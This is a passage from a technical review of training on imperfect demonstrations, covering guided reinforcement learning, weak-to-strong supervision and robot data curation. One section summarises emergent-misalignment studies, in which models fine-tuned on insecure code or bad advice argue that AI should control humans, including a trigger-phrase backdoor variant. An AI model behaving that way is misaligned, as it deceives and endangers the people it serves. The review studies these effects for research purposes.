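4. The advantage multiplies the gradient of every token, so a wrong guided attempt contributes no gradient.
5. If guidance never leads to a correct answer, the entire second term disappears and only the GRPO term remains.

The proof is correct under its assumptions, but the zero comes from taking the maximum in step 2, and standard group normalisation does not produce it. Suppose a model makes three unguided attempts at a problem, one of them correct, and a fourth attempt follows the expert. The table compares the advantages under both rules, with α and R equal to 1.

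| Attempt | Reward | Standard GRPO over all four | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 1 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Unguided | 0 | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| Unguided | 0 | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| Guided, wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |

Standard GRPO makes the wrong guided attempt less likely, while MENTOR ignores it. Removing this penalty may be useful, because a wrong solution often contains many correct steps, and a negative advantage makes those less likely too. If the guided attempt is right instead, its advantage is +1 under standard GRPO and +0.67 under MENTOR.

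Jiang and colleagues' proof does not establish their further conclusion that performance cannot fall below that of standard GRPO. The objective divides by the total number of tokens in all attempts, including those with an advantage of zero. If half the tokens belong to wrong guided attempts, the gradient from the unguided ones is halved. A useless expert would also slow training, because guided attempts take time. In the paper's measurements, a training step took 627 seconds with MENTOR and 244 with GRPO.

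### Ignoring wrong solutions or penalizing them

*Beyond Where to Look* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an explicit outcome filter, which removes expert solutions with wrong answers. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve geometry problems with images, using solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. As in LUFFY, each group contained one expert solution and seven attempts by the learner.

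With GRPO, the average score on five benchmarks was 58.46 with the filter, 57.50 without it and 57.16 without any expert solutions. With DAPO, a related training rule, the averages were 59.51, 57.93 and 56.92.

Lu and colleagues justify the filter by arguing that wrong solutions should not supervise the learner. But without the filter, group normalisation gives a wrong solution a negative advantage if the learner has solved the problem at least once. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether it is better to ignore wrong expert solutions or to penalise them. Ignoring them seems better, but the difference is small. With GRPO, removing the filter lowered the average score by 0.96 points, less than the 1.10 points lost by changing a setting of the token weights from 5 to 7.

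The filter also doesn't remove every effect of a wrong solution. The solution contributes no gradient, but its reward of zero still counts in the group mean. If all the learner's own attempts are right, they therefore get positive advantages, whereas without the expert's solution their advantages would be zero. This side effect is probably harmless. MENTOR avoids it by computing the mean from unguided attempts only.

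In MENTOR's own experiments, accuracy on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, was 76.8% with GRPO, 79.4% with guided attempts added and 81.4% with the changed advantages as well. On AIME 2024, the figures were 14.2%, 14.6% and 18.3%. These results support the complete method when the expert is competent, but Jiang and colleagues report no experiment with a misleading expert.

### Errors that the filters miss

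The proof assumes rewards of 0 or 1, but the experiments also gave a small reward for using the required format. For the Llama model, the answer had a weight of 0.8 and the format 0.2. If all three unguided attempts are wrong and only one has the right format, their average reward is 0.067. A guided attempt with a wrong answer in the right format has a reward of 0.2, so its advantage is +0.133, and training makes its misleading reasoning more likely. This can happen when the model often gets the format wrong, which is most likely early in training. A designer could prevent this by setting the advantage to zero whenever the answer is wrong.

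Correct answers with faulty reasoning are a harder problem. Lu and colleagues warn that rewarding only the final answer lets a model succeed through spurious correlations, but their filter uses the same reward. Suppose an expert can solve 60% of a set of multiple-choice questions and guesses among four options on the rest, inventing an argument each time. Removing the wrong answers reduces the share of solutions with invented arguments from 40% to 14%. If the expert can solve only 10% of the questions, the share falls only from 90% to 69%.

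The weighting in MENTOR adds to this problem. A correct guided attempt has an advantage of 1 − m, which is 1 when the learner always fails and 0.1 when it succeeds nine times out of ten. A lucky argument therefore has the most influence on problems that the learner cannot solve, where it has no successful attempts of its own to offset that argument.

In tasks without an automatic checker, another model often has to judge the answers. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested CHORD on medical questions with a language model as the judge. Scores rose from 76.8 with rewards alone to 80.6 with CHORD-μ and 81.3 with CHORD-φ. The average answer also grew from 685 tokens to 1,395 with CHORD-μ and 1,128 with CHORD-φ. Since judges may favour long answers, the higher scores don't necessarily mean the medical reasoning improved.

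A filter based on such a judge works only if the judge and the expert make different mistakes. If 20% of expert solutions are wrong, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, only 2.7% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If the judge shares the expert's misconceptions and also accepts 90% of the wrong solutions, 20% of the accepted solutions are still wrong.

The proof also does not apply to a plain imitation loss, so a designer who adds MENTOR's clipped advantages to a system like CHORD would still have to filter the demonstrations used in the imitation term.

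### Tests with weaker experts and noisy guidance

Zhang, Xie and colleagues compared solutions from DeepSeek-R1 with those from a weaker expert, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as training data for the tool-use task. The learner was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model whose style was closer to the weaker expert's. Switching to the weaker expert raised accuracy from 77.6% to 78.1% with CHORD-μ and from 76.1% to 77.7% with imitation followed by rewards. Accuracy with CHORD-φ hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.3%. A solution's style can thus matter as much as the expert's strength. But the weaker expert was far larger than the learner, so this was not a test of bad demonstrations.

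Good solutions can also harm a particular learner. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, its accuracy on AMC fell from 33.1% to 22.5%. Accuracy reached 39.1% with rewards alone, 36.2% with imitation followed by rewards, and 41.9% with CHORD-φ. Keeping only solutions with correct answers would not have prevented the drop from imitation if DeepSeek-R1's answers were right, because such a filter does not measure whether the learner can use a solution.

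Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested noise more directly in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*. Their learner searches the web to answer questions, and the demonstrations are lists of actions that led to an answer. The learner first tries each problem without help. It receives some of the actions in its prompt only if every attempt fails, and a binary search finds the smallest number that leads to success. The demonstration weight is therefore zero for every problem the learner solves unaided.

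The researchers inserted irrelevant actions into the demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four search benchmarks.

| Guidance | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 | 15.3 |
| Clean | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 | 20.4 |
| 10% irrelevant actions | 39.8 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 19.0 |
| 20% irrelevant actions | 29.1 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 17.6 |

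Even with 20% irrelevant actions, guidance was better than no guidance on all four benchmarks. The higher GAIA score with 10% noise is probably due to chance, so the drop at 20% may be partly chance too. Irrelevant actions waste the learner's time but do not steer it towards a wrong answer, so the experiment tests noisy demonstrations rather than systematically wrong ones.

### Strong models trained on weaker supervision

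In all these studies, the expert was more capable than the learner or at least supplied a plan that worked. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) instead used weak models to supervise stronger ones. It studied what might happen when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, with the weak models standing in for the people.

They first trained a weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a stronger model on those labels alone. For comparison, they also trained the stronger model on correct labels, which gave an upper limit. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

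(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60% and the upper limit is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that copied the weak model perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of it.

The students usually did better than their supervisors, probably because a pretrained model has already learned a lot about the task and the weak labels mainly indicate which task to perform. The learner has w = 1 and receives no rewards, but its earlier training is a second source of evidence. Simple imitation recovered a substantial part of the gap on many language tasks, but only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

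Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tasks with another weighted sum:

loss = (1 − α) × disagreement with the weak labels + α × disagreement with the model's own confident predictions

Here w = 1 − α. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 early in training, so w fell to 0.25. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The second term helps a student keep a confident answer when its supervisor is wrong, but it would equally help the student keep a confident mistake.

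Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues point out that the errors of small models may be unusually hard to imitate. Human errors appear throughout the text that language models train on, so a strong model might imitate them more easily. In that case, systematic human errors would do more harm than the experiments suggest.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a student can outperform its teacher without any pretraining, so pretrained knowledge is not the only possible explanation for this result. In the paper's simple networks, the student has many more features than the teacher, and it has to stop training before it also learns the teacher's errors.

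*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from labels to worked solutions. Strong models that imitated the reasoning of considerably weaker ones sometimes gained nearly as much as they would have from reinforcement learning. This suggests that even a mediocre demonstrator can teach a useful way to work through problems.

A strong student can also perform worse than its weak supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that this often happens when the data differ from the supervisor's training data. Such a shift can turn the supervisor's scattered errors into consistent ones, which imitation does not correct. To address this, the paper proposes combining several weak supervisors and learning how much weight to give each.

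### Narrow flawed demonstrations that change behaviour elsewhere

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) showed that flawed demonstrations can also change a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the one demonstrated. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so.

The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended harmful acts, for example, or argued that AI should control humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, about 6% of the trained model's answers were misaligned.

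Several controls narrow down the cause:

- A model trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers, so fine-tuning on code was not enough.
- A model trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it for a security class, showed almost no misalignment. The flawed code alone therefore does not explain the effect.
- A model trained to comply with harmful requests behaved differently. It accepted such requests far more often than the insecure-code model, but gave fewer misaligned answers to the open questions.
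- When the insecure code appeared only after a trigger phrase, so did the misaligned answers. Tests without the phrase would have missed the problem, as with the backdoors described earlier.

The second control is especially informative because the demonstrated actions are identical and only the situation differs. Deceiving a user suggests a different kind of demonstrator than helping a teacher does. This resembles inferring goals from behaviour, where one set of actions fits several explanations. The model seems to learn about the demonstrator's character as well as how to write the code.

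Later studies support this interpretation. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect without code, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for changes in the internal activity of affected models and found a feature associated with morally questionable characters in the training text. Strengthening this feature made a model more misaligned and weakening it reduced the misalignment, which is stronger evidence that the feature contributes to misalignment than a correlation would be.

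This explanation leaves open why a model doesn't learn to give bad advice in only one field. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour if training also penalizes changes in other fields. Without that penalty, the model tends to learn the general version, which fits the data with a smaller change to the model and is more stable.

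These results show another limit of outcome filters. A program that only checks whether code runs and returns the right output would give the insecure examples a reward of 1, so the filter would keep them. A test of programming ability would probably not reveal the broader change in the model's behaviour. If the program also checked for security flaws, the filter would remove the insecure examples, but only because the designer had anticipated that fault.

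Other remedies change the training context or the finished model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues added an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training examples, then left it out when they tested the model. This greatly reduced the misalignment, in line with the security-class control. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore an affected model's normal behaviour. Both remedies take little work, but a developer must first suspect the demonstrations or notice the change in behaviour.

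## Human-collected robot data and tests of tools that find bad demonstrations

Few robot recordings come with an automatic check like the one a program can run on a language model's answer to a mathematics problem. Researchers therefore try to find the bad recordings before training. In this process, called curation, they score each demonstration and then remove some or give them less weight.

### How much the operator matters

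The standard reference on differences between operators is *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). In the study, six people steered simulated robot arms, each giving 50 demonstrations per task. Two operators were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. In the Can task, the arm moves a drinks can into a bin. In the harder Square task, it puts a square nut on a rod. The table gives the success rate in percent for plain cloning and for a cloned policy with a memory of earlier observations.

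| Operators | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Square, plain | Square, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Adequate | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Experienced | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Experienced and inexperienced | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |

Each figure is the best result at any point in training, so all of them are somewhat optimistic. The first three rows use 100 demonstrations each and the last uses 200. On Square, adding the inexperienced operators' recordings made plain cloning worse, but the policy with memory got better, if anything. (The variation between training runs is large enough that part of the improvement could be chance.)

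Mandlekar and colleagues also tested offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded rewards without any practice. One such method, BCQ, beat plain cloning on recordings from partly trained agents, with 75.3% against 64.7% on Can. On human recordings it did much worse than cloning, even when the data set paired one success with one failure for every starting position (44.7% against 64.0%). Most of the simulated experiments with degraded demonstrations used artificial agents as demonstrators, so their results may not apply to human demonstrators.

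The effect is larger in newer data from untrained users. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* compares the six-operator data with Layman2, a collection from 15 non-experts on the same two tasks. Without filtering, the same learning method succeeded in 87% to 97% of attempts when trained on the six operators' data and in 5% to 44% when trained on the non-experts' data, even though it had more time per attempt in the second case.

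The same paper includes a study with five older adults, four aged 79 to 86 and one who did not give an age. Each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of a robot arm opening a microwave, and the researchers used each person's recordings to fine-tune π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy. The five fine-tuned policies succeeded in 0%, 10%, 15%, 15% and 35% of 20 attempts each.

### Recordings with the wrong instruction

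Many recent robot policies also take a written instruction, so a recording can be bad even if the operator did everything right. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, study recordings of competent behaviour paired with the wrong instruction, such as "open the oven" for a video of someone closing it. Checking the motion alone would not reveal the mismatch.

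Their method converts each camera's video and the arm's own sensor readings into vectors. For each source, it finds the 30 most similar recordings and counts how often each instruction appears among them, then compares the recording with each task's average. It combines the results from all sources, giving less weight to any source that fits many tasks about equally well. If the most probable task differs from the written instruction, it flags the recording and proposes a replacement instruction.

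Holk and colleagues replaced 30% of the instructions in two real-robot data sets with wrong ones. On the larger set, which has 2,980 demonstrations of handling bottles and mugs, the method found 99.2% of the wrong instructions, and 99.9% of the recordings it flagged were faulty. It proposed the right instruction for 97.9% of the mismatches it detected.

In LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, removing the flagged recordings raised the success rate of trained policies from 58.7% to 77.5% on one group of tasks but lowered it from 86.2% to 83.2% on another. Holk and colleagues suggest that the scene was enough to identify the task in the second group, so the policy could succeed without using the instruction. When they kept the scene and changed the instruction, the policy trained on unfiltered data grasped the familiar object in 40.3% of attempts and the requested one in 28.3%.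 The policy trained on filtered data grasped the familiar object in 14.3% and the requested one in 41.4%. An ordinary test of success can therefore miss the damage caused by wrong instructions in the training data.

On the smaller real-robot data set, removing flagged recordings raised success from 73.8% to 78.8%, while correcting their instructions instead raised it to 90.0%. The difference was clearest for placing an object, where success was 50% without changes, 40% after removal and 65% after correction. These three figures are rough because each comes from only 20 attempts, but it makes sense that a good movement with the wrong instruction is worth keeping.

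The study does not show how common such mismatches are, because the researchers planted them. In the simulated tasks, they used the vectors from the detection method to decide where to plant errors, and they acknowledge that this helped the method correct them. The method also assumes that most instructions are right. If a laboratory labelled every "pick" as a "place", the labels on similar recordings would agree and the method would not detect the error.

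### What each signal can detect

Other tools look for bad behaviour in the recordings themselves. They rely on different evidence, and each has its own blind spot.

| Signal | What it measures | What it needs besides the recordings | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness or frequency content | How steadily the arm moves | Nothing | A smooth movement that is wrong |
| Outlier detection | How unusual a recording's summary statistics are | Nothing | A common mistake |
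| Disagreement with similar demonstrations | Whether others behaved differently in similar situations | Mostly good demonstrations nearby | A mistake that most neighbours share |
| Similarity to trusted demonstrations | Distance from known good behaviour | A trusted set | A mistake that the trusted set shares |
| Influence on a trusted set | Whether training on the recording makes the policy predict trusted actions better | A trusted set and a trained policy | A mistake that the trusted set shares |
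| Influence on trial runs | Whether training on the recording makes success more likely | Trial runs with reliable outcomes | A failure that the trials do not trigger |

The operator who lifts every cup by the handle would score as well on smoothness as he did on the entropy-based estimate of competence. If he made most of the recordings, he would not be an outlier either.

### An audit with shaky movements and dropped objects

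These tools have usually been tested by their inventors on their own data. Two audits from June 2026, both by Aarav Bedi, compare several of them on the same planted defects. Both test whether a score separates clean recordings from defective ones, and whether a policy trained on the filtered data succeeds more often.

AUROC measures how well a score detects defective recordings. It is the probability that a randomly chosen clean recording gets a better score than a randomly chosen defective one. AUROC is 1 when every clean recording scores better than every defective one, 0.5 when the score is no better than chance, and 0 when every defective recording scores better.

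In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) used a simple simulator in which an arm carries an object to a goal, and made 40% of the recordings defective. One set of defects was small disturbances: shaky actions, a rapid tremor, recordings cut off halfway and unnecessary detours. The other defect was an early release, in which the gripper drops the object while carrying it. Bedi trained each policy on 150 demonstrations, tested it on 50 attempts, and repeated this with three random seeds.

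The scores were:

- smoothness of the arm's speed;
- entropy, which here means the amount of variation in the actions, with more variation counted as better;
- length of the recording;
- isolation forest, a standard outlier detector that splits the data at random and flags recordings that only a few splits are enough to separate from the rest;
- an ensemble of action-based features;
- nearest neighbours, the distance to the most similar recordings, including where the arm went;
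- trajectory alignment, the agreement between the arm's path and the typical path in the data.

| Score | AUROC, small disturbances | AUROC, early release | Policy success after filtering, early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Length | 0.63 | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3% |
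| Ensemble | 0.00 | 0.29 | 32.0% |
| Entropy | 0.00 | 0.47 | 30.7% |

The policy succeeded in 36.0% of attempts when trained on unfiltered data that included early releases, and in 62.7% when trained only on clean recordings. Nearest neighbours was the only score that clearly helped, closing 45% of this gap (the paper describes it as a third). Trajectory alignment detected the defect nearly as well but hardly improved the policy.

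The action-based scores failed even though the gripper command is one of the recorded actions. They summarise a whole recording in a few numbers, which discards information about when the gripper opened. Bedi notes that he partly built this failure into the test by choosing one defect that appears in the action statistics and one that does not.

The AUROC of 0.00 for entropy means that the same score with the opposite sign would have detected the small disturbances perfectly. Choosing the sign requires guessing what bad data look like, such as whether bad operators repeat themselves or are shaky.

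For small disturbances, the success rate was 55.3% without filtering, 72.0% with clean data and 71.3% with the isolation forest. The smoothness filter reached 70.0% although it detected no defective recordings, and the ensemble reached only 56.0% although it ranked almost every defective recording as more suspect than every clean one. These results varied by up to 20 percentage points between seeds, so they are weak evidence of which filter is best.

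### An audit where four-fifths of the data are bad

Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, used a LIBERO task in which an arm has to carry a bowl to a plate. The data set had 16 clean demonstrations and 64 in which the gripper opened while lifting the bowl. A policy trained on all 80 succeeded in 3.3% of attempts, and one trained on only the 16 clean demonstrations succeeded in 93.3%.

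At first, most scores seemed to detect the defect perfectly, because successful recordings ended after about 325 steps and failed ones continued to the limit of 500. Bedi then cut every recording to 324 steps, which removed the difference in length but kept the early release in 91% of the defective recordings. He also reversed the sign of entropy, added a score for how late the gripper opens, and changed the ensemble to combine this timing score with smoothness.

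| Score | AUROC, full recordings | AUROC, equal lengths | Policy success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper timing | 0.96 | 0.80 | 13.3% |
| Ensemble | 1.00 | 0.76 | 91.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.00 | 0.71 | 58.9% |
| Trajectory alignment | 1.00 | 0.64 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.98 | 0.45 | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest | 1.00 | 0.44 | 3.3% |
| Entropy | 0.00 | 0.28 | 77.8% |

Better detection did not lead to better policies. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.14 between the last two columns, while the figures in the table give 0.07, but both are close to zero. Gripper timing, which Bedi designed for this defect, had the best AUROC but one of the worst policies. The paper calls that policy the worst, but the isolation forest's was worse.

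The design of the test explains part of this. Each filter kept the 60 recordings it ranked highest out of 80, but only 16 of the 80 were clean. Even a perfect ranking would therefore have kept 44 defective recordings, or 73% of the training data, compared with 80% before filtering. Yet two policies reached about 90% success, so their success must have depended on which defective recordings remained. A likely reason is that the policy averages conflicting gripper commands and drops the bowl once the average crosses a threshold, so a small change in the data can make the difference between near-certain success and near-certain failure. The nearest-neighbour results fit this explanation, since two runs near 90% and one at zero would produce their average of 58.9% and standard deviation of 41.7 points.

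Three of the scores (isolation forest, nearest neighbours and trajectory alignment) also used known clean demonstrations as their reference. A designer who already had clean demonstrations would have little need for a filter on this task, because 16 of them were enough to reach 93.3%.

Both audits are small, with three seeds and one task each, and both use scripted defects. They are good evidence that detection accuracy can be misleading, but weak evidence for ranking the scores.

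### Unusual demonstrations and harmful ones

An outlier detector finds recordings that differ from the rest of the data set, but the harm a recording causes depends on what a policy does after training on it. Suppose 40 of 1,000 recordings show cups on the left end of the shelf, where the operator has to reach around a post. These recordings are longer and less smooth than the rest, but only they teach the robot how to reach those cups. The detector would remove them first, and it would keep every recording of the handle grasp if that grasp is common.

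Recordings with mistakes can also contain useful recoveries. An operator who misses a cup and tries again shows the robot what to do after a miss, which a flawless operator never does. The study with older adults keeps some untidy recordings for this reason.

Whether a recording does harm also depends on the learner. On the Square task, the inexperienced operators' recordings lowered the success of plain cloning by 12 points but apparently raised the success of the policy with memory by 7. A score computed from the recordings alone would be the same for both policies, so it could not correctly measure harm for both.

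### Ranking recordings by spectral power

Even so, cheap scores can work well on real operators, whose mistakes may be easier to find than planted ones. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* proposes ranking recordings by the power spectrum of the gripper's position. A Fourier transform expresses a movement as a sum of slow and fast oscillations. The score adds up the power at every frequency f for the three coordinates of the position:

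W = Σ |X₁(f)|² + |X₂(f)|² + |X₃(f)|²

A lower W is supposed to mean a smoother and better recording. The designer computes W for every recording and removes a chosen fraction of them, starting with the highest values. Scoring a whole data set took about ten seconds, compared with five or six hours for the competing methods.

The table gives success rates in percent after removing half of the data. Each figure is an average over both tasks, with exact object positions and with camera images as input. "Skill labels" means keeping the half with the best ratings, and DemInf scores how much the situations in a recording reveal about the actions.

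| Filter | Six operators | 15 non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 25 |
| Skill labels | 93 | 50 |
| DemInf | 94 | 48 |
| CUPID | 88 | 19 |
| Spectral power | 94 | 55 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the non-experts' data. Spectral ranking also did slightly better on that data than the skill labels did, another sign that skill and usefulness are not the same. For the five older adults, removing 40% of the recordings raised average success at opening the microwave from 15% to 38%, and all five policies improved. DemInf reached 27%.

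It is less clear that the score measures smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies equals the number of time steps multiplied by the sum of the squared positions. The paper's formula therefore depends only on the length of the recording and the gripper's distance from the origin of the coordinates. A gripper that moves along a line through positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a power of 4 at the highest frequency, and one that jerks back and forth through 1, 3, 2 and 4 has a power of 16, but both have a total of 120. A recording that stays in the same region for twice as long has four times the score.

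The researchers' software may differ from the printed formula, for example by leaving out the slowest oscillations. If it follows the formula, the method mainly removes long recordings. This could still work, because Mandlekar and colleagues found that less skilled operators take longer. The paper compares its score with path length and jerkiness but not with duration, so ranking by duration might have worked just as well. That ranking would also favour a failed demonstration in which the operator quickly drops the cup.

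### Estimating harm with influence functions

Influence functions estimate how performance would change if a demonstration had a slightly different weight, without retraining the policy. Let J be the policy's expected reward. The influence of demonstration d is

influence(d) = −(∇J)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

The last factor, ∇ℓ(d), is the gradient of the cloning loss on d, which is that demonstration's pull on the policy's parameters. H contains the second derivatives of the average loss over all demonstrations. Multiplying by the inverse of H converts this pull into how far the parameters would move, given the opposing pull of the other data. ∇J describes how much that movement would change the reward. Removing one of n demonstrations changes J by about −influence/n.

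Suppose three of ten recordings show the handle grasp and seven show the body grasp, with the usual success rates of 40% and 90%. A policy that clones them uses the handle 30% of the time and succeeds in 75% of attempts. If its only parameter is the score (logit) of the handle, a handle recording has ∇ℓ = −0.7, H is 0.21 and ∇J is −0.105. The influence is −0.35, so removing one of the ten recordings, a handle one, should raise success by 3.5 points. Retraining on the other nine raises it by 3.9 points, to 78.9%. Removing a body recording instead should lower success by 1.5 points, and retraining shows a drop of 1.7.

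In a real task, nobody knows ∇J. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the influence from trial runs in three steps:

1. They train a policy on all the demonstrations, let it attempt the task several times and give each run a value of +1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. For every action in every run, they calculate how much a little more weight on a given demonstration would have raised or lowered the log-probability of that action.
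3. They add up these effects over each run, multiply the sum by the value of the run, divide by its length and average over all runs.

A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed runs more likely. The designer can remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations or use the score to choose among new ones. Agia and colleagues report that training on less than 33% of the data, chosen by this score, can produce state-of-the-art results on the simulated benchmark that includes Can and Square, with similar gains on real robots. The method also found demonstrations that had taught the policy to rely on irrelevant features.

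In the comparison with spectral ranking, by contrast, CUPID lowered average success from 58% without filtering to 53%. A rival group ran this test and removed half the data in every case, but the result does suggest that CUPID needs careful use. One weakness is that its estimate depends on a contrast between good and bad runs, although Agia and colleagues say the method does not need to observe both and list this as an advantage. If every run fails, all the values are −1 and the effects in step 2 should average out to zero over many runs, so the ranking would mostly reflect chance.

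Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use a small set of trusted demonstrations instead of trial runs. Their method, QoQ, leaves out H and scores each recorded pair of situation and action by

score(s, a) = max over trusted pairs (s′, a′) of g(s′, a′) · g(s, a)

where g is the gradient of the action's log-probability, scaled to length 1. The score is high if training on the recorded pair would move the policy in the same direction as training on some trusted pair. QoQ averages the scores over each recording and keeps the N best recordings. Taking the maximum means that a recorded grasp counts as good if it matches a trusted grasp, even if it has nothing in common with the trusted movements towards the bin.

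On a simulated data set of 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to place a can, 99.4% of the data that QoQ kept came from successful attempts. A policy trained on this selection succeeded in 99.2% of attempts, compared with 76.0% for the best rival method. On 60 successful and 40 failed recordings of a real robot arm trying to grasp a banana, QoQ raised the share of good data from 58.7% to 83.6%. The resulting policy succeeded in 86.7% of attempts, compared with 56.7% for the best rival.

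Lee and colleagues used ten successful demonstrations as the trusted set in both tasks, and they chose N to equal the true number of successful recordings, which a designer would not normally know. In the simulated task, they also cut the reaching movement from the trusted recordings because it was the same in successes and failures. These conditions favour QoQ. The bad recordings were also outright failures, such as missed grasps, so the tests do not show whether QoQ can find a demonstrator who completes the task poorly.

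### What false alarms cost

In the audits, 40% and 80% of the recordings had planted defects, and the failure rate in the QoQ experiments was between a third and a half. If bad recordings are rare, most of the recordings an accurate detector flags will still be good.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 demonstrations are bad, and a detector flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It flags 18 bad demonstrations and 98 good ones, so only 16% of the flagged demonstrations are bad. If 400 of the 1,000 were bad, the same detector would flag 360 bad demonstrations and 60 good ones, so 86% of the flagged demonstrations would be bad.

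This is a strong detector. If the scores of good and bad recordings follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.97, which matches the best result in Bedi's first audit. Nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.86 for early releases. With the same false-alarm rate, a detector with that AUROC would find only 12 of the 20 bad recordings, and 11% of its alarms would be correct.

What a designer should do with the flagged recordings depends on how harmful it would be to lose good data. Removing all 116 would reduce the share of bad recordings from 2% to 0.2%, but would also discard a tenth of the good ones. That may be acceptable if the lost recordings are a random sample, but not if they include all 40 recordings of the left end of the shelf. Checking the 116 by hand would find the same 18 bad recordings without losing any good ones, and would take about an eighth of the work of checking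 all 1,000.

Removing a fixed share can be worse. Discarding half of the data, as in the main test of spectral ranking, would lose at least 480 good recordings to remove at most 20 bad ones. Even a designer who knew the true number and removed exactly 20 recordings would catch only about 11 bad ones with the stronger detector.

The threshold for keeping data can matter more than the choice of score. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Self-Supervision for Robotic Manipulation* scores segments of imperfect recordings by their similarity to 300 expert demonstrations. On a task of stacking two cubes, success was 84.0% when the researchers used the imperfect data only to pretrain the network, and 88.0% when they also cloned the segments that scored above 0.9. Success fell to 43.8% with a threshold of 0.7 and to 17.2% with no threshold, even though the method gives imperfect data a low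 weight. The range of safe thresholds was narrow, and the researchers found the best one by training and testing a policy at each of seven values.

### When the reference is also wrong

The results of influence functions and similarity scores depend on the quality of the outside evidence they use. If all ten of QoQ's trusted recordings showed the handle grasp, recordings of that grasp would get the best scores and the filter would remove recordings of the body grasp. The policy would then fit the trusted set better, so a test on that set would seem to confirm the choice. Tests of a trusted set as a defence against attackers also assume that the set is clean.

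A single bad recording in the trusted set can make QoQ score bad demonstrations as highly as good ones, because its maximum rule uses only the best match. Suppose nine trusted recordings show the body grasp and one shows the handle grasp, with a gradient similarity of 1 between matching grasps and 0 between different ones. Both grasps then score 1, whereas an average over the trusted set would give the body grasp 0.9 and the handle grasp 0.1. Lee and colleagues found that the maximum worked better than the average in their tests, where the trusted set was clean. The similarity score for imperfect segments also uses the best match, so it has the same weakness.

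QoQ can also use trial runs, which avoid the need for trusted demonstrations. In a test with a cabinet door, Lee and colleagues ran a policy 20 times, used the 5 successful runs as the trusted set and subtracted the scores based on the 15 failed runs. The policy trained on the filtered data succeeded more often than the original policy. But a person or program has to judge which runs succeeded. If this judgement is wrong at random in 20% of runs, the average strength of CUPID's signal falls to 60% of its full value, because each wrong label cancels a correct one. More runs can compensate for the weaker signal.

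Consistent errors are more serious. Suppose the sensor registers a success whenever a cup touches the shelf, and cups lifted by the handle always touch it before they fall over. The handle grasp then appears to succeed 100% of the time, compared with 90% for the body grasp. In the example with ten recordings, the influence of a handle recording changes from −0.35 to +0.07, and the method starts to remove recordings of the better grasp. More trial runs would make the estimated success rates more precise without correcting the ranking.
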